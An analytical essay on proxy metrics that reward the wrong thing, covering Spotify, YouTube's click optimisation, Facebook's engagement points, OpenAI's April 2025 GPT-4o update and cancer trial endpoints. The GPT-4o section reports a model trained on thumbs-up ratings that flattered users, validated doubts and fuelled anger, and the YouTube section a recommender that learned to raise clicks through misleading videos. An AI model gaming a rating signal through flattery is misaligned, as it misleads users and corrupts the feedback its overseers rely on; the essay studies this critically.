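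A surrogate index may not solve this. Many companies predict each customer's lifetime value from early behaviour, and Schultzberg warns that if such a model gives a lot of weight to likes, a team can raise the prediction just by raising likes. He suggests tracking each component separately, since a gain from only one of them is suspicious. Spotify also often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch to measure outcomes such as six-week retention.

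Delay makes the problem worse. Companies often evaluate teams every quarter, so a team can get credit for raising the proxy and move on to other work before anybody knows what happened to retention. The team then has little reason to avoid proxy gains that don't improve retention.

The account is an anecdote on a site that promotes Spotify's experimentation software. But the outcome in it stayed flat instead of reversing, and failures of that kind are probably more common and less likely to make the news.

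### YouTube's clicks

In YouTube's best-known proxy failure, engineers applied machine learning to recommendations in 2011 and set the system to maximise clicks, as engineering director Cristos Goodrow recalls in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views rose quickly, which at first looked like a success.

The team found that viewers often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. Somebody looking for footage of a fight might click on a video whose thumbnail showed a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. A viewer who opened four misleading videos before finding the footage would add five views instead of one, so worse service produced a higher view count.

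On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited the site and watch time increased. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube's announcement of the switch, compares the old method to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it.

Creators had also helped to move the proxy. One phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Businessworld reports that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear after the change.

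YouTube's recommender clearly learned to raise clicks without giving viewers what they wanted, but it's less clear how much it learned about influencing them. A system that only predicts the next click will promote a misleading thumbnail because it attracts clicks, but it would gain nothing from the viewer's frustration afterwards. A system that got credit for the whole chain of clicks would be rewarded for keeping people searching. It isn't clear from public accounts whether YouTube's system was trained this way.

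YouTube took roughly a year to correct the problem, but it could have discovered it within weeks, without waiting for a slow outcome. It found the problem by comparing two quick measurements. Watch time is also a quick proxy, available as soon as somebody stops watching.

Later in 2012, YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* described creators who were trying to raise the new proxy. Some had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. The company said neither approach would work, because it was counting how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

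YouTube later concluded that watch time could also mislead, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they would rather have skipped. According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings. The company checks those predictions against answers it did not use to train the model.

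### Facebook's comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. According to internal documents quoted in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), another reason for the change was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

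The company gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. It then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before the multipliers, a post with 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments would score 1,600, while a post with ten likes and 100 significant comments from people arguing would score 3,010.

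In Facebook's tests in August 2018, the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed its users that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had gone down. Whether the proxy failed depends on which slow outcome it was meant to stand for, because the points were a reasonably good proxy for daily use but a bad one for whether people found their time valuable.

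In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that under the new ranking his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list that mocked white people, had 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, so it had its own reasons to object. But an outside report from 2019, which Nieman Lab (2021) describes, also found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns.

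Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had caused its posts to go from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, according to an internal Facebook report from April 2019. This is unusually direct evidence of people changing what they produce to suit a proxy, but it's one team's estimate of its own behaviour.

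In a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), an analyst found that Polish parties' negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. But one of the two main parties had turned more negative in 2015, before the 2018 change, and the other became more positive on its main page afterwards. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' campaigning took place elsewhere. It seems fairly clear that the reward for negative posts increased, but less clear how much the parties changed in response.

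An A/B test would probably miss this kind of response. If Facebook tries a new ranking on 1% of users, publishers have almost no reason to change their posts. After the launch, publishers write for the new ranking, and everyone sees those posts, including any users Facebook kept on the old one. Comparing the two groups would then miss much of the harm, however long the test ran.

Facebook made corrections slowly. The list of internal Facebook documents published by Gizmodo includes one on filtering "engagement-bait", bullying and excessive comments out of the metric. In the spring of 2020, the company reduced the boost for civic and health posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares. By October 2020, it had also cut the weight of an angry reaction from five points to zero.

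More than two years after the ranking change, staff proposed extending the reshare change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. The correction therefore still had to do well on the proxy it was supposed to correct.

### GPT-4o's thumbs-up

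OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a clear case of training on a quick proxy going wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but nobody was testing specifically for flattery. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI decided to trust those results over the testers.

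The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so good ratings in the test were poor evidence that the replies had improved. A fault in the ratings could therefore distort both the training and the test results.

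OpenAI's explanation is also tentative. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It hasn't published a comparison with a model that had every change except the new reward. Still, the explanation fits the laboratory experiments in which chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to agree with those users.

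OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But it withdrew the model within days, so nobody found out whether people would have tired of the flattery or grown attached to it.

### Teams, producers and learned systems

| Case | Proxy | Slower goal | Who moved the proxy | How it came to light | Time until a correction |
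| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team described by a Spotify data scientist | Not named | The team's main long-term metric | Product team | Long-term data | Not stated |
| YouTube | Clicks | Value to viewers | Learned recommender and creators | Staff studied viewing behaviour | About a year |
| Facebook | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | Time well spent, and continued use | Publishers and parties, with ranking that favoured their posts | User surveys and complaints | About two years for civic and health posts |
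| GPT-4o | Ratings of replies | Long-term satisfaction | Model in training | Testers' doubts, then use by the public | Four days from the start of the rollout |

The YouTube and GPT-4o cases are the most direct evidence of what a system will learn. In both, engineers gave a learning algorithm a quick signal, and the system learned to raise it in ways its designers didn't want. Nobody at OpenAI decided that GPT-4o should flatter people. But clicks and ratings come almost immediately, and neither case shows a system learning to change people gradually over weeks or months.

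At Facebook, people did most of the adapting. The ranking promoted posts likely to start an argument, so producers supplied more of them, which could raise the total number of points. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there was an incentive to change producers. There is no evidence that the ranking models' training revealed this incentive, because nothing in the published documents suggests that the models were rewarded for what producers wrote next.

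The Spotify case shows how a selection loop can keep a version that moves only the proxy, even if the people running the loop don't intend to mislead anyone. It provides little evidence about whether an algorithm would find the same change, because the team knew what it was changing, though it may have been mistaken about the benefits.

### How these cases became public

We can't estimate from these cases how often proxies fail in this way, because each became public for an unusual reason. YouTube described its case after the new metric had succeeded. Former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed the company's internal documents. OpenAI had to explain behaviour that many of its 500 million weekly users could see.

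People rarely write about a change that raises a proxy by 1% and does nothing else. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year and 1% of them produce such a change, for a total of 500 cases in five years. If only one of them is striking enough to become public, an outsider can't tell this platform from one that had a single case.

This could also make failures look more common than they are, as the workshop participants suspected was happening with reversals. A platform where the proxy worked in 9,999 tests and failed spectacularly in one might be known only for that failure.

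Companies also choose which part of a result to report. YouTube says watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Sigerson and colleagues report an initial loss for what appears to be the same change, but YouTube doesn't mention one.

The influence that matters most for users may be the least likely to be reported publicly. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was blatant. Milder flattery that slightly improved ratings might have stayed in place.

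### Cancer research and the wait for results

Counting every project in a field avoids the problem of relying on striking cases. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) did this for cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, a working paper they revised in 2015, to find out whether companies avoid research that takes a long time to produce a result.

A trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients already survive for many years. For example, a trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18. A private company paid for the short trial and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one. Companies have less to gain from long trials because a drug's patent usually starts when they invent it, so each year of testing uses up some of the patent's term.

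The researchers matched a registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and estimated

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{trials}] = \exp(\alpha + \beta S + \lambda' X),$$

where $S$ is a group's five-year survival rate and $X$ contains controls such as the number of patients. A survival rate ten percentage points higher went with 8.7% fewer trials, and controlling for the number of patients hardly changed this. Advanced cancers that had spread had nearly 12,000 trials, and cancers that had not spread had just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials tried to prevent cancer.

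This pattern could arise even if companies aren't too impatient, because early cancers might be harder to treat and everybody would rather have a useful drug sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. The larger drop in private trials fits their claim that delay discourages companies more than it should, although the registry lacked funding information for about half of the trials.

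They also compared cancers for which regulators accept different kinds of evidence. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts blood cell counts and related measures in place of survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and those with longer survival didn't have fewer trials. The deadliest blood cancers, for which survival data come quickly, had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, we would expect even the deadliest ones to have extra trials.

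Quick endpoints also made it worthwhile for companies to do research they would otherwise not have done, and patients seem to have benefited. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially where survival was already fairly long and the quick endpoint saved the most time. Budish and colleagues estimate that if other cancers had had equally short waits, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. They call this estimate rough, and their 95% interval for the value of those years runs from $7 billion to $172 billion.

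The argument depends on the endpoint being valid. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid endpoint could attract more research without helping patients live longer. Others think this is already happening. The opinion article *Cancer medicines* (2024) argues that the endpoints offering the fastest path to market have dominated "whether valid or not". In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* (2023), only 12% of blood cancer trials used overall survival as their main endpoint, compared with 35% of solid tumour trials. The paper suggests that longer survival may explain the difference but doesn't necessarily justify it.

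The cancer study provides evidence about which projects people choose when some results take much longer than others. It compares different diseases, so it doesn't show that research has moved towards quick trials over time. It also doesn't show companies improving blood counts without helping patients.

Unlike a recommender in training, a company can look up how long a trial will take and decide against it before it starts. Both may still end up doing little that takes years to pay off. For cancer patients that was a loss, because the neglected work included early treatment and prevention.
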